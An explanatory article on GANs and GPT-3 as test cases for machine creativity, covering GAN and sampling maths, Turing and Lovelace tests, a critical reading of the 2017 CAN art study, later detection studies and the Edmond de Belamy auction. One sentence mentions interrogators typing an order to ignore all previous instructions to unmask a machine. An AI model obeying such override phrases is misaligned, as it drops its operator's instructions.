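# GANs and GPT-3 as test cases for machine creativity and human-like text

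## How GANs and GPT-3 generate, and what they were tested for

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) and GPT-3 are machine-learning systems that produce new pictures or text after training on existing examples. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN, which was for several years the leading method for making artificial photographs and paintings. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a language model from the American company OpenAI. By 2022, gallery visitors, newspaper readers and academic specialists had all met work from such systems, and many could not tell it from a person's. Commentators took this as evidence on the much older questions of whether a machine can be creative and whether it can pass for a human.

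Whether a machine can produce something new is a separate question from whether its output passes for human work. A skilful pastiche passes for human work but adds nothing new, and a machine might produce something new that nobody would mistake for a person's. The value of the evidence depends on how the systems work and what the tests measure.

### How a GAN makes a picture

A GAN consists of two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that training sets gradually. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and different numbers give a different picture. The discriminator takes a picture and returns the probability that it came from the training collection rather than from the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two networks to counterfeiters and police, where each side's progress forces the other to improve.

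Training repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw a batch of random inputs and run them through the generator to get a batch of fakes.
2. Draw a batch of real pictures from the training collection.
3. Adjust the discriminator's parameters slightly, so that its output goes up on the real pictures and down on the fakes.
4. Draw new random inputs, and adjust the generator's parameters slightly so that the discriminator's output on the resulting fakes goes up.

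The generator never receives a training picture. The only information it gets about the collection is the direction in which its fakes would have to change for the discriminator to score them higher.

In symbols, the two networks play a game over one quantity, $V$:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \underset{\text{real pictures } x}{\text{average}} \log D(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{random inputs } z}{\text{average}} \log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)$$

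Here $x$ is a real picture, $z$ a random input, $G(z)$ the fake that the generator makes from it, and $D$ the discriminator's output. The first term is largest when the discriminator gives real pictures a 1, and the second when it gives fakes a 0. Training updates the discriminator to raise $V$ and the generator to lower it, which the generator can do only through the second term. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and adds that this version is mostly of interest for theory. It is less useful in practice because the early fakes are so crude that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. The second term then barely changes as the fakes change, so the generator gets almost no guidance. The 2014 paper therefore suggests having the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which leads to the same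 end point but gives the generator more guidance early in training.

That end point matters for everything people later read into GAN pictures. Hold the generator fixed and consider one particular picture $x$. Write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for how often it turns up among real pictures and $p_g(x)$ for how often the generator makes it. The picture's contribution to $V$ is

$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x)),$$

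and setting the slope of this to zero gives the best possible discriminator:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

If a picture is three times as common among the real ones as among the fakes, the discriminator should give it a 3/4 probability of being real. If the generator matches the data, so that $p_g(x) = p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for every picture, that probability is 1/2 everywhere, and even a perfect discriminator can do no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator does best only at this point, where $V$ equals $-\log 4$. Any mismatch between the two distributions makes $V$ larger.

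The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step, neither of which real training guarantees. The same paper already warned that the generator can collapse, turning many different random inputs into the same picture.

### How GPT-3 writes

GPT-3 is an autoregressive language model: it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each depending on the text so far. The probability it assigns to a whole passage is a product of next-token probabilities:

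$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

GPT-3 generates text one token at a time. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then a program draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model can process only 2,048 tokens at once, so text further back has no influence. Training adjusted the largest version's 175 billion parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in a huge body of text, drawn largely from the web.

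A setting called temperature, $T$, can change the probabilities the program uses to draw the next word. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the model gives "sofa" 64%, "roof" 32% and "moon" 4% (invented figures, with all other words left out). At temperature 1 the program draws at these rates. At 0.5 "sofa" rises to 80%, "roof" drops to 20% and "moon" drops to about 0.3%. At 2 the figures are 51%, 36% and 13%. Prose generated at a low temperature is safe and repetitive. Raising the temperature makes it odder, and enough odd words in a row lead to nonsense, because each word becomes part of the text that the next choice depends on.

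There is little evidence for calling temperature the "creativity parameter", as writers on language models often have. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) reports only a weak link between temperature and novelty in machine-written stories, and a loss of coherence as temperature rises. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) counts text as novel only if it is both original and good. With the open model OLMo-7B, novelty by this measure rose with temperature at first, then fell as quality declined, and the turning point varied by task. Neither result comes from GPT-3, but the sampling method is the same.

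A user steers GPT-3 through the prompt, the text it has to continue. Brown and colleagues distinguished prompts with only an instruction ("zero-shot") from prompts with one worked example ("one-shot") and prompts with as many examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). If a prompt lists English words, each followed by its French equivalent, and ends with an English word alone, the most likely continuation is a French word. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

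Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged, whereas fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learns a task from the examples in the prompt or recognises one from its training. When someone judges a GPT-3 poem or essay, part of what they are judging may come from the prompt, which a person wrote.

### Why fooling people looked like the right measure

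Both systems are trained to match the distribution of their data. A GAN's generator is at its best when its pictures have the same distribution as the real ones, and GPT-3's training error is lowest when its probabilities equal the frequencies in human writing. If either system reached this ideal, no judge could beat the 50% accuracy of guessing between two equally likely answers. It was therefore natural to show people the output and measure how close to 50% they came. People who judge a GAN's pictures this way are doing the discriminator's job. The abstract of the GPT-3 paper lists among the main results that human evaluators had difficulty telling the model's news articles from those of human journalists.

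A perfect match would force people to guess, but they may also guess for other reasons. They see only a handful of samples, and they may not know what to look for or be trying very hard. A discriminator that sees thousands of pictures can detect a flaw, such as a lack of variety, that no single picture reveals.

Matching human work also differs from adding to it. Neither training objective contains a term for originality. A generator that replayed its training collection at random would leave a discriminator tested on that collection at 1/2 without making anything new. To show that their network had not memorised the training set, Goodfellow and colleagues printed the nearest training picture next to their samples of handwritten digits and small photographs. They also stated that the samples were drawn at random, not hand-picked. Many later displays of machine art and prose included neither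 assurance.

### Turing's game and his forecast

The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea of testing a machine by whether people can tell it from a person. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with a game. In the opening version, an interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to say which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. On the standard reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* supports, the machine has to pass for a human of either sex, against a real person who wants the interrogator to get it right.

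The interrogator may ask about anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet, solves a chess problem, and takes half a minute to add two numbers, getting the sum wrong by a hundred. Turing explains that a well-programmed machine would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would reveal that it was a machine. To do well in the game, a machine has to resemble people, including in their weaknesses, and might have to hide its strongest abilities.

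Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. This is a modest standard, because a machine could meet it even if interrogators did clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this forecast from the test itself, which anyone may make longer or give a higher pass mark. Programs at the end of the century fell far short of Turing's standard. In 2014 the organisers of one competition announced a pass because the chatbot Eugene Goostman had fooled 33% of its judges, but the trial was far too small to show how an average interrogator would do. The forecast has since come true, about 25 years late. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports five-minute,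 three-party games with students and online workers as interrogators. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular kind of young person, interrogators took it for the human in 73% of games and were therefore right in only 27%.

### Questioning a witness and judging a finished work

Most of the evidence about GANs and GPT-3 comes from detection tests, which are simpler than a Turing test. People look at a picture or read a text and say whether a human or a machine made it. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) calls such tests "static" because the judge has only what the machine happened to produce, whereas the interrogator in a Turing test can follow up a weak answer, change the subject or set a trap.

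Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games, but they did best when they wrote something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or typed a command such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. The reader of a finished article can do neither, which is a considerable loss. Jones and Bergen point out two more advantages of Turing's three-party form. The interrogator compares a machine directly with a person, instead of with a vague idea of how people write, and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine. Many detection tests show one item at a time, so a judge can call everything human and still score 50%.

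People can also choose which finished works to show. A tester, curator or newspaper editor may generate fifty outputs and show the best. In a live conversation, people judge every reply, including the bad ones.

Turing would have wanted to question a machine poet. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied with an imaginary oral examination in which the examiner asks a sonnet's writer why the poem compares someone to a summer's day, whether a spring day would do as well, and what is wrong with a winter's day, since Christmas is one. If the machine kept giving satisfactory answers, he thought, Jefferson would hardly dismiss it as an "easy contrivance". A detection test of poems omits this questioning. It is still a fair measure of a common situation, since most people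 meet a text or a picture without its maker at hand. It is also the only version of the test available for GAN portraits, because a GAN cannot answer questions.

### Lovelace's objection and the tests named after her

Passing for a person would not settle whether a machine can create. The classic doubt that it can dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, reprinted on the website Classics in the History of Psychology, she wrote that the Engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do. She was warning against exaggerated hopes for the Engine, but later writers turned her remark into a claim about all machines.

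Turing had several replies. Lovelace had no evidence that machines could originate things, he observed, but that does not show that they cannot. Nobody can be sure that their own original work did not grow from a seed that a teacher planted. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, because machines surprised him all the time. He thought people overlook this because they assume that whoever knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. He expected critics to answer that the surprise was a creative act of his own mind and no credit to the machine, and replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote that the teacher of a machine that learns will often be largely ignorant of what goes on inside it, which fits GANs and GPT-3 better than anything he could have tried out in 1950.

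Turing's argument is weakest where it moves from originating something to surprising someone. Delacroix, in *What got lost in translation*, asks what was lost in that move. One answer is that surprise depends on what the observer knows and can be easy to produce. A roll of a die can surprise the person who throws it, and so can GPT-3's output at high temperature.

*Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) argues that Turing's test encourages programmers to set out to fool judges, knowing that they have done no more than that. It proposes the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes if it produces an output, if it can repeat the process (so that the output is not a hardware fluke), and if neither the designer nor someone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how the machine produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy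 questions whether Turing's test needed this correction. It argues that people originate something whenever they talk, since they keep producing new sentences that suit the occasion, and that a conversation already tests for this.

The third condition is hard to apply to neural networks. No engineer can explain a particular adjective in a GPT-3 story by inspecting the model's 175 billion parameters, but the same engineer can explain quite well how the story came about from the training text, the prompt, the temperature and the random draws. If that second kind of explanation counts, GPT-3 fails the test, and so will any other system. Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, reports this as a standing criticism. Anyone able to build the machine could, given time, explain its output, and even for a learning system could work out what data it must have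 had. If only an explanation from the parameters counts, large neural networks pass rather easily, with bad output as well as good. In April 2020, a few weeks before the GPT-3 paper, Bringsjord told the online magazine Mind Matters (2020) that a novel "of the right sort" would get his attention, provided he could check that it contained no stored passages. This is hard to check for a model trained on much of the web.

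Riedl's replacement test leaves out the designer. A human evaluator names a type of work and a set of conditions. Riedl's example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy and his girlfriend saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The machine passes if the evaluator agrees that the result is the requested type of work and meets every condition. A referee rules out demands that an average person could not meet. The evaluator adds conditions one by one until the machine fails, which gives a score for comparing systems. The work does not have to be beautiful or better than amateur. The test suits prompted models well because the conditions can go straight into the prompt. However, it mostly measures the ability to follow an unusual order, and Lovelace had already granted that the Engine could do a version of that.

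### New, surprising and valuable

*Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously* notes that psychologists most often define creativity by two criteria, originality and usefulness. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden calls an idea or artifact creative if it is new, surprising and valuable, and treats creativity as a matter of degree.

"New" may mean new to the person who has the idea, which Boden calls P-creativity (for psychological), or new in human history, which she calls H-creativity (for historical). A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare made the comparison first. For a trained model, the nearest equivalent of being new to the person is being absent from the training data. This was easy to check for the small picture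 collections of 2014. It is much harder for GPT-3, where a striking phrase may be a quotation that the reader does not recognise.

Boden describes three kinds of surprise, each matching a way of being creative. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as in a poetic image. Exploring finds something that an existing style already allowed, which she compares to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was always on the map. Transforming changes the style itself, like re-routing the motorway, so that a previously unthinkable idea becomes possible.

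Boden remarks that a computer can produce new combinations for ever, but the hard part is finding those with a link that people can follow and care about. Raising GPT-3's temperature does not help with that. A GAN is well suited to exploration. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in small steps from one random input to another, the generator gradually turned one handwritten digit into a different one through intermediate shapes. In some of the older art programs that Boden describes, a person supplied the judgement of value by picking the most pleasing images in each round, and the program bred the next round from them. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, held that AI can model all three forms of creativity, and that whether a computer could "really" be creative is a philosophical question with no clear answer. Many of the usual objections to computer creativity concern how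 a work was made, so they would stand however good the work was.

The training objective of a 2014-style GAN works against transformation. When the GAN trains on paintings, the objective rewards the generator for matching them and penalizes it for departing from their styles. In 2017, a group of researchers changed the objective to give the generator an incentive to depart from them.

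## A GAN built to break with known styles, 2017

Computer scientists at Rutgers University in New Jersey, working with an art historian and a Facebook researcher, built the new objective into a variant of the GAN called the Creative Adversarial Network (CAN). *CAN* (Elgammal, Liu and colleagues, 2017) starts by arguing that an ordinary GAN can emulate art but cannot create it, because its discriminator would accept even copies of stored paintings. Adding style labels would let a user order a Baroque or Cubist picture, but the team wrote that no creative artist today imitates the Baroque except ironically. In *The AI-Art Gold Rush Is Here*, Ahmed Elgammal, who runs the Rutgers laboratory, says of GAN pictures, "That's not art, that's just repainting."

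The argument applies to the ideal end point of training, which real GANs often don't reach. Elgammal and colleagues also trained an ordinary GAN on the paintings they used for CAN. At CAN's resolution, it generated appealing compositions and colour contrasts, but no recognisable figures, subjects or genres. It departed from art history because it failed to imitate it, whereas the team wanted a network whose objective rewards departure, but only up to a point.

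### How much novelty people like

To decide where that point lies, the team drew on the work of two psychologists. Daniel Berlyne (1924–1976) studied arousal (how alert or excited a person is) and listed the properties of a work that raise it: novelty, surprise, complexity, ambiguity and puzzlingness. People tend to like a moderate amount of these, because too little bores them and too much repels them, so a graph of pleasure against these properties (the Wundt curve) rises and then falls. Repetition also dulls the effect, a process psychologists call habituation.

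Colin Martindale (1943–2008) developed a theory of art history in which artists must keep making their work more stimulating because audiences get used to it. Artists increase the stimulation only as much as they need to, because a big jump would put people off. Martindale called this the principle of least effort. When a style allows no further increase, artists break with it.

Elgammal and colleagues chose the theory partly because a program could implement it, but it leaves out much of what artists do. Elgammal later conceded in The Conversation that the program works without the social context, such as people, places and politics, that inspires human artists.

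### "Art or not" and "which style"

CAN's generator works like any other GAN's and makes pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Its discriminator differs in having two outputs. One is the usual probability that a picture is real, which the team interprets as "art or not art". The other is a list of probabilities, one for each of 25 styles from the Early Renaissance to Pop Art. The discriminator learns the styles from 75,753 labelled images of paintings from the website WikiArt. The styles are unevenly represented, with 13,060 Impressionist paintings and 98 action paintings.

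Training adjusts the generator so that its pictures score high as art while the style probabilities stay as even as possible. The style-ambiguity loss measures how far they are from even:

$$L_{\text{style}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\frac{1}{K}\log p_k + \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)\log(1-p_k)\right]$$

Here $K$ is the number of styles and $p_k$ the probability that the discriminator gives to style $k$. With only two styles, say Baroque and Cubism, the loss is lowest, at about 1.39, when the discriminator is split 50/50. It rises to 1.83 at 80/20 and about 4.62 at 99/1, and grows without limit as the discriminator approaches certainty. The simpler entropy formula is also optimal at an even split, but the team wanted a heavier penalty for a picture that clearly belongs to one style. At 99/1, their loss is about 20 times as steep as the entropy.

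The two signals conflict because the easiest way for a picture to score as art is to resemble some known kind of art, which the style-ambiguity loss penalises. Pictures that do well on both should be close to existing art without fitting any style label.

Ambiguity is an imperfect stand-in for novelty, though. The loss is lowest when a picture seems equally likely to belong to each of the 25 styles. A picture in a new style that the discriminator could confidently rule out as Baroque would increase the loss. In Boden's terms, the objective favours exploring the gaps between known styles over transforming them.

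CAN's pictures are mostly abstract, without figures or a clear subject. Elgammal and colleagues asked whether this was novelty or a failure to imitate. Their control was a version of the network that learned the styles but lacked the style-ambiguity loss. Its pictures contained rough portraits, landscapes and religious scenes. The same design could therefore imitate to some extent, and adding the loss removed the figures. This is good evidence that the loss affects the pictures, but weaker evidence that it makes the network creative. A portrait carries many clues to its period, so leaving out the sitter may simply be an easy way to confuse a style classifier.

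### The four experiments

Elgammal and colleagues wanted to use human art that counts as creative now, since a comparison with Impressionism would only have tested imitation. They chose 25 paintings shown at Art Basel 2016, the leading contemporary art fair, and 25 Abstract Expressionist paintings made between 1945 and 2007, many by famous artists. They compared these with 125 pictures from CAN and a set from an ordinary GAN. All the pictures appeared at 512 by 512 pixels, and in the first three experiments ten people answered questions about each one.

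In Experiment I, 18 workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, saw one picture at a time. They said whether an artist or a computer had made it, then rated how much they liked it. In Experiment II, also on Mechanical Turk, people first rated how much they liked each picture and how novel, surprising, ambiguous and complex it was, then said whether an artist or a computer had made it. The team expected people who had thought about a picture to be less likely to answer at random.

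In Experiment III, 21 people rated their agreement with four statements on a scale from 1 to 5: that the picture looked intentionally composed, that they saw a structure emerging, that it communicated with them, and that it inspired them. There was no ordinary GAN in this round. The main results of Elgammal and colleagues were:

| Pictures | "Artist", Exp. I | "Artist", Exp. II | Intention, Exp. III | Inspiration, Exp. III |
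|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAN | 53% | 75% | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary GAN | 35% | 65% | – | – |
| Art Basel 2016 | 41% | 48% | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Abstract Expressionists | 85% | 85% | 2.8 | 2.3 |

CAN beat the ordinary GAN in both experiments, but the first compared them under unequal conditions. The ordinary GAN's pictures in Experiment I were only 64 pixels wide, so the team had to enlarge them eightfold, but enlarged CAN's only twofold. In Experiment II, both networks worked at 256 pixels, and CAN's lead fell from 18 points to 10. At that resolution, even the ordinary GAN outscored the Art Basel paintings, 65% to 48%, so a network evidently did not have to depart from known styles to beat them.

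The results of Experiment III surprised the team, who had predicted higher ratings for the human art. CAN's pictures scored higher than both human sets on all four statements, but they averaged only 2.7 on communication and 2.5 on inspiration, below the midpoint of the scale. On average, people disagreed that CAN's pictures inspired them, and disagreed more about the paintings from Art Basel. The statement about intention also mentioned "the artist's intentionality", which assumes there was an artist.

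Only Experiment IV isolates the style-ambiguity loss. Art history students compared pictures side by side, one from CAN and one from the control network without that loss. They chose CAN's picture as more novel 59.47% of the time and as more appealing 60% of the time, a modest advantage over the 50% expected from guessing. This is still the paper's best evidence for the team's main idea, because the students judged novelty directly and the two networks differed only in the loss. Some of the advantage may come from a preference for abstraction over clumsy portraits and landscapes.

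### Whether people "could not distinguish" the pictures

According to the paper's abstract, people "could not distinguish" CAN's art from the work of contemporary artists at top art fairs. If so, they would have answered "artist" about equally often for both. In Experiment II, they gave that answer for 75% of CAN's pictures and 48% of the Art Basel paintings, so they did respond differently to the two sets, but were more often wrong than right. Given equal numbers of each, people answering at these rates would be right only about 37% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

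Participants did better with the Abstract Expressionists, getting 66% correct in Experiment I and 55% in Experiment II by the same calculation. Some of that accuracy may come from familiarity, since the team had expected people to recognize these works as made by artists.

The team picked the Art Basel paintings at random after excluding any with clear figures or obvious brush strokes, which might have given a human maker away. This is reasonable for a comparison of abstract compositions, but it removes two of the features by which people ordinarily recognise a painting, so the result does not extend to contemporary art in general, or even to the rest of the fair. The set was also not entirely contemporary, since six of the 25 works date from between 1956 and 1989, including two by David Smith and one by Andy Warhol. Another six are by just two artists, Xuerui Zhang and Xiaorong Pan.

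The samples were also small. Eighteen people supplied all the answers in Experiment I, averaging about 150 each, and a different eighteen might have answered differently. The human sets held only 25 pictures each, and the Art Basel scores varied widely from one picture to the next. Based on the reported spread, CAN's 12-point lead over Art Basel in Experiment I is borderline, at only about twice its standard error. The 27-point lead in Experiment II is much stronger statistically.

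The CAN pictures were the same in both experiments, yet the share of "artist" answers rose by 22 points when people were asked last who had made them. Elgammal and colleagues took this as confirmation that people answer less randomly after some thought. But random answering would have pulled every set towards 50% in Experiment I, and the Abstract Expressionists stayed at 85% in both experiments, while the Art Basel paintings moved closer to 50% in Experiment II, from 41% to 48%. Answering five questions about qualities such as novelty and ambiguity first may instead have encouraged people to treat an odd abstract picture as art. Replacing the crude 64-pixel pictures may also have contributed, because it changed what people were comparing CAN's pictures with. Whatever the cause, a result that changes this much between two versions of a survey is a poor measure of how human the pictures look.

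### The authors' caution and the headlines

The body of the paper is more careful than its abstract. Elgammal and colleagues pointed out that a system that copied human art perfectly would score even higher on the artist-or-computer question without being innovative. They called the meaning of the higher ratings in Experiment III debatable, and left open why people ranked CAN's pictures above the Art Basel works. They wondered whether the judges preferred older styles, in which case CAN's success might mean that its pictures were "not that creative".

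The headlines left out most of this. Futurism's *AI Can Now Produce Better Art Than Humans. Here’s How* generalized from a test of 25 filtered paintings to human art as a whole. Hyperallergic's *Humans Prefer Computer-Generated Paintings to Those at Art Basel* mentioned the filtering but attributed Experiment II's 75% and 48% figures to the 18 judges of Experiment I. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI Project Produces New Styles of Art* was more careful, reporting that viewers could tell CAN's pictures from the Abstract Expressionists' and quoting the team's open question.

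Elgammal later described the results less cautiously than the paper had. In The Conversation he wrote that people could not tell the difference, and cited the 75% as proof but left out the 48% for Art Basel and the 85% for the Abstract Expressionists. He also said they had used words like "inspiring" and "communicative" about the pictures, although these words came from statements the researchers had written for them to rate. By then the program's work had been exhibited in four cities under the name AICAN, and one picture had sold for $16,000 at a New York auction in November 2017.

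### Later tests with paintings

Later studies with more participants and newer image generators support a weaker claim than the abstract's: most people are slightly better than chance at telling machine paintings from human ones, and they make predictable mistakes.

Harsha Gangadharbatla's 2021 survey followed the much larger auction sale of a GAN portrait in 2018. Free Malaysia Today's *Human and AI-created artworks* (2021) reports that over 200 people recruited through Amazon took part, and that a majority correctly identified only one of five machine-made landscapes. On each of the other four, more than 75% were wrong. Guessing would have produced an error rate of about 50%, so the results do not support the conclusion, which the press drew again, that people cannot tell the difference. Dazed's *Most people can’t distinguish between AI and human art* reports that people tended to credit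 representational pictures to humans and abstract ones to machines. Elgammal's judges could not use this rule, because the team had left out paintings with clear figures.

People made fewer errors in a 2020 study by Ragot, Martin and Cojean, which Gajewska summarises in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025). They correctly recognised human paintings 66% of the time and machine-made ones 56% of the time. They did better with portraits (69%) than with landscapes (53%).

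To avoid raising suspicion, Andrew Samo and Scott Highhouse of Bowling Green State University told participants only that they would be rating a series of pictures, without mentioning AI. According to Bowling Green State University's *Machine learning* (2023), people who then had to name the source were right 50–60% of the time and felt only about 50% confident. They still rated the human pictures higher, especially for self-reflection, attraction, nostalgia and amusement. The result was the opposite in Experiment III, which used a different selection of human and machine pictures. The preference also varied between studies. In *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence*, which used 50 pairs of pictures, people preferred the machine's picture when they knew nothing about its origin, while a separate group identified the machine's picture more often than chance.

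In the largest test by far, held in late 2024, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten asked readers to judge whether each of 50 pictures was made by a human or a machine. Human artists had made 24 of them, and the other 26 came from image generators, most of which work from a written prompt. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed 542,208 judgments by 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human*. On average, people judged 60.6% of the pictures correctly. They labelled 63% of the human pictures as human, but also 42% of the machine-made ones. With this many people, the result is clearly better than guessing, though readers who volunteer for such a test are not representative of the public.

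As at Rutgers, the pictures were hand-picked. Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?* explains that the organiser dropped machine-made pictures with garbled text or misshapen hands, and avoided human works that were obviously made by a human. The 60% therefore measures how well people do without those giveaways. Style misled them badly. Most people called every Impressionist picture human except the Gauguin, which was the only one a human had made. Practice seems to help, as professional artists scored 66%. Five people got 49 of the 50 right.

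An average near 50% can also hide large differences between pairs of paintings. Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, showed 356 people six human paintings, each beside a machine-made counterpart, and 54.9% of the answers were correct. People did better than chance on three pairs. On two others, 60% and 67% of them mistook the human painting for the machine's, as happened with CAN and Art Basel.

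Chen and colleagues also found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite, which may help to explain that reversal. This figure allows for how human the picture looked to everyone else and how often each person answered "human". The link was about as strong for machine-made favourites as for human-made ones. In both of Elgammal's surveys people liked CAN's pictures somewhat more than the Art Basel paintings, and in Experiment II they rated their liking before they named the maker. The explanation is uncertain, because Elgammal and colleagues saw only a weak correlation between liking and "artist" answers in Experiment I. If liking did lead people to answer "artist", the 75% partly reflects how much they liked the pictures.

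## A GAN portrait at auction, 2018

On 25 October 2018, less than a year after a picture from Elgammal's network sold for $16,000, the auction house Christie's sold a portrait from an ordinary GAN for $432,500. *Portrait of Edmond de Belamy* shows a blurred man in a black coat and white collar, placed towards the top left of a canvas with bare patches. The network's training did not reward departures from known styles, so the portrait is the kind of work that Elgammal dismissed as "just repainting". Christie's advertised it as the work of a machine, so the bidders knew how it was made. The sale is therefore not evidence that people mistake GAN pictures for human ones, but it started an argument about who deserves the credit for them.

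### How Obvious made the portrait

Obvious is a collective of three friends from Paris, Hugo Caselles-Dupré, Pierre Fautrel and Gauthier Vernier, who were about 25 and had no formal art training. Caselles-Dupré, a doctoral student in machine learning, described their method to the art blogger Jason Bailey in *The Truth Behind Christie’s $432K AI Art Sale* (Bailey, 2018). They collected portraits from WikiArt, which had also supplied the paintings for CAN, using a scraper, a program that automatically downloads material from a website. They then removed some unsuitable pictures, such as those with two faces. Christie’s puts the collection at 15,000 portraits from the 14th century to the 20th in *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*.

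Obvious then trained a DCGAN (deep convolutional GAN), a well-known design for image networks, using free online code. Sharper GANs existed by 2018, but the group could not afford the computing power to train them. Caselles-Dupré attributed the distorted faces to the discriminator, which he said looks for features such as a face and shoulders and is easier to fool than a human eye. Once the discriminator classifies a smudged face as real, further training does little to make the generator improve it.

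Artists who use a GAN commonly pick from hundreds or thousands of outputs. Obvious kept eleven, much as newspaper editors later chose among GPT-3's drafts, and arranged them as the family tree of the fictional Belamys. The group tried several programs for enlarging the low-resolution images, printed the portrait of Edmond on a canvas 70 centimetres square and framed the print in gilt. "Belamy" comes from *bel ami*, a French rendering of Goodfellow's name.

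The group wrote the formula for the GAN game in ink at the bottom right, in place of an artist's signature. The formula used to produce the picture may have been slightly different, because the public DCGAN code that Caselles-Dupré named trains its generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$, the practical substitute that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in 2014.

Several Paris galleries had turned Obvious away before a collector, Nicolas Laugero-Lasserre, bought one of the portraits for about €10,000. According to *The AI Art at Christie’s Is Not What You Think* (Bailey, 2018), Christie's then approached Obvious and estimated Edmond at $7,000 to $10,000. Three telephone bidders, an online bidder in France and a man in the room competed for it (FG Art Lifestyle, *Christie’s Fall Prints and Multiples Sale Achieves $13.2 Million*). After more than six minutes, bidding ended at $350,000 (Artnet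 News, *The First AI-Generated Portrait Ever Sold at Auction Shatters Expectations*). The buyer's premium, the auction house's fee, brought the total to $432,500. The winner, one of the telephone bidders, remained anonymous.

### Publicity for an artificial author

Obvious had courted journalists from the start by crediting the software. The group announced in a January 2018 press release that an artificial intelligence had "managed to create art", and its motto was "creativity isn't only for humans". Christie's likewise told readers in an article that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind". In the same article, Caselles-Dupré more carefully said that if the artist is whoever creates the image, then it is the machine, but if the artist is whoever has the vision and wants to share the message, then it is Obvious.

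He had dropped the motto by the time of the sale. He told Bailey that it was "a big mistake" and "clumsy communication" from a time when nobody was paying attention. He still saw "some form of creativity" in a GAN, because it produces images that are not in its training set. That standard is low, since a blurred average of two portraits would also meet it. More recently, in Sorbonne University's *When art meets artificial intelligence*, he defined art by a person's desire to express a message and said that algorithms cannot, for the moment, have any intent.

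### The dispute over Robbie Barrat's code

Robbie Barrat, a 19-year-old artist and programmer, had posted code online in 2017 for generating portraits with a DCGAN, along with networks he had already trained. On the day of the sale, he posted some of the networks' output next to Edmond. *Fool the Discriminator*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his complaint that "they really just used my network and are selling the results".

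Obvious admitted using Barrat's code. Caselles-Dupré told one reporter that the group had changed only a small percentage of it, but getting it to work took a lot of effort. He told Bailey that they had mostly used Barrat's scraper, had taken the GAN from another public source, and had trained their own network. He offered a video as partial proof.

The artist Tom White ran Barrat's published network without changes and got portraits that look almost exactly like Edmond. White called the work "appropriation", though he conceded he could not prove where the work came from. The likeness is weaker evidence than it seems, because two DCGANs trained on the same WikiArt portraits should produce similar blurred sitters even if neither is a copy of the other. No one has proved that Obvious sold the output of Barrat's own network.

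Barrat's open-source licence allowed others to use the code, so the complaint was mainly about manners. According to the London Review of Books, Caselles-Dupré repeatedly asked Barrat for help and changes to the code in late 2017, without mentioning a plan to sell the results. Caselles-Dupré says that Obvious asked permission, that Barrat agreed and wanted a reference to his code, and that the group put one on its website.

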